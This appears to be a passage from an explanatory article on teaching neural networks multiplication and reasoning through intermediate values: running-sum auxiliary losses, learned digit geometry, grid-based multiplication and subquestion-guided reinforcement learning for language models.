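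Process supervision in mathematics differs from Google's penalty because it rewards correct steps and usually has no hidden shortcut to punish. In both cases, though, the grader sees only text. A model that writes "carry the 1" earns the same reward whether the next forward pass uses that step or the model gets the answer another way. In the first case, training on the step has changed the computation.

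### Training a running sum into the hidden states

Researchers can avoid the text by training the hidden states to contain an intermediate value. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this with a two-layer transformer that had to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the product starting with the ones digit.

After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It learned the digits at either end of the product but never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

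The middle digits are hard because each depends on many pairs of digits. In 47 × 36, for example, one can work out each digit from a running sum, which consists of the digit products for that column plus the carry from the column before:

| Column | Digit products | Carry from before | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
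| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last digit of the running sum is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 1,692.

Bai and colleagues attached a small readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer. Each readout had to predict the current running sum from a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's output. They then trained the network to reduce two kinds of error at once:

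total loss = ordinary loss on the written digits + λ × average (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

The number λ sets the weight of the extra term. If a readout predicts 46 when the running sum is 49, the error adds 9 to the squared error, even if the network writes the correct digit. Training a probe leaves the network fixed, but this training also adjusted the network to make the running sum readable. With the extra term, the two-layer network multiplied correctly 99% of the time without writing any intermediate steps.

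The decomposition created a computation here. The same architecture, trained only on questions and answers, had not found a way to multiply, so there was no successful procedure for the running sum to reveal. The extra loss made the running sum readable from the hidden states, and the network probably uses it to compute the answer. The answer doesn't pass through the readouts, so the network could have stored the sum and ignored it, but then the middle digits would probably not have improved. Intervening on the stored sum would test directly whether the trained network uses it.

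### The part that nobody specified

The running sum specifies what the network should compute for each digit but not how to collect the products. Bai and colleagues found that the network formed a tree of attention. First-layer heads attended to pairs of digits, and the second layer could retrieve the required information from those earlier positions. One second-layer head also attended to all the necessary digits at once, which the extra loss had not prescribed.

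The researchers studied a related network in more detail. They first trained it on written steps that gave the school method of multiplication in full. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, with a total of 408. The researchers then gradually removed the steps, eight tokens at a time, until only the question and answer remained and the network had to multiply without writing them. It did so with 100% accuracy.

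The finished network seems to organize the multiplication differently from the written steps, which multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time. Its first layer stored products of individual digits, and its second layer gathered the ones needed for each digit of the answer, which is closer to working column by column. A probe could also read the column's running sum much more accurately from this network than from the one that had failed, although the written steps never stated that sum.

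The network represented the digits themselves in a way that no pupil learns. In its last layer, the ten digits lay roughly at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, were at matching corners. Three numbers are enough to describe this shape for a digit *n*:

cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

The first two numbers give a digit's position on the pentagon, and the third is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. An attention head combined two digits by adding their weighted representations. The possible results formed ten clusters, each arranged like a small copy of the whole pattern. Mathematicians call this way of combining two sets of points a Minkowski sum. The researchers had not programmed this operation, as the University of Chicago points out in its account of the study.

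This geometry comes from the network trained on disappearing steps, and the network trained on running sums may not have it. In both cases, though, people supplied some intermediate values and training determined much of the procedure. The human steps alone are an incomplete description of either network, and may be misleading about the one trained on written steps.

### Other ways to teach multiplication

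Multiplication can also be made learnable without the running sum. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. They reversed the order of the output digits, used a deeper network, started with shorter numbers and balanced the training examples. A network that succeeds at multiplication has therefore not necessarily learned to predict running sums.

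Wei argues that the difficulty networks have with multiplication comes from how researchers present the task. When a network reads two numbers as a row of digits, it has to combine digits that are far apart. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a small network to update each cell from its neighbours. The network had only 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of up to six bits, but it multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers with 4,096 bits.

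Wei imposed more of the human method than Bai and colleagues did. The grid already contains the digit products, which are the first stage of long multiplication. Wei then trained the network to predict the correct next state of the grid from random points in the procedure, so it had to learn only how to move the products and carry.

Wei also gave the grid to transformers and other common networks. The networks learned to predict a single update perfectly, but failed when they had to apply it repeatedly to larger numbers. A network trained on every step can therefore get each one right in isolation and still be unable to carry out the whole procedure.

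### Taking the subquestions away

People rarely know a useful intermediate value for every problem they give a large language model. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) supplied subquestions during training instead. They trained a model to write the subquestions, usually two per problem, and rewarded it when the subquestions were in the right format and another model solved the problem at least once with their help. People therefore chose the form of the decomposition and how to judge it, but they didn't approve the individual steps.

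The researchers then trained a second model on mathematics problems. When it did badly on a problem, they gave it the subquestions, let it try again and kept some of the correct solutions. They trained it to produce those solutions from the original problem alone, so that it would no longer need the subquestions.

Some of the benefit persisted on tests without subquestions. Across eight such mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary outcome training and 26.5% after training with subquestions. Doubling the number of attempts in ordinary training gave 23.2%, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Three other models showed smaller gains over ordinary training, between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

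Removing the subquestions during training seems to have been essential. On four of the tests, the full method averaged 35.4%, and training without subquestions averaged 30.4%. A version listed as not removing the guidance averaged 31.0%, losing nearly all of the benefit. Presumably that model learned to produce good solutions when given the subquestions, which helped little when they were absent.

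A further experiment kept the subquestions in the prompt during both training and testing. The model improved faster at first but later fell behind the one that was not given them. Chen and colleagues think it came to rely on the subquestions and explored fewer approaches of its own.

Giving subquestions for every problem was also worse than saving them for difficult ones. When the researchers did this and also removed a special prompt that kept the guided solutions apart from the model's ordinary ones, the average fell to 28.9%, lower than with no subquestions. They suggest that outside guidance can conflict with the way a model already solves a problem.

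These results measure accuracy, so they don't show that the trained model generates the subquestions, either in writing or internally. Training may just have made it more likely to try a useful approach. The subquestions are also often too general for a solution to show whether the model used them. In one problem, 28 of the 50 students in a class take part in a mathematics competition, 21 belong to the science club and 6 do neither, and the task is to find how many do both. The first subquestion is how to use the information "to apply principles of set theory", and the second is how to set up equations relating the sets. A model that calculates 28 + 21 − 44 = 5 has arguably followed both, but the same is true of almost any correct solution.
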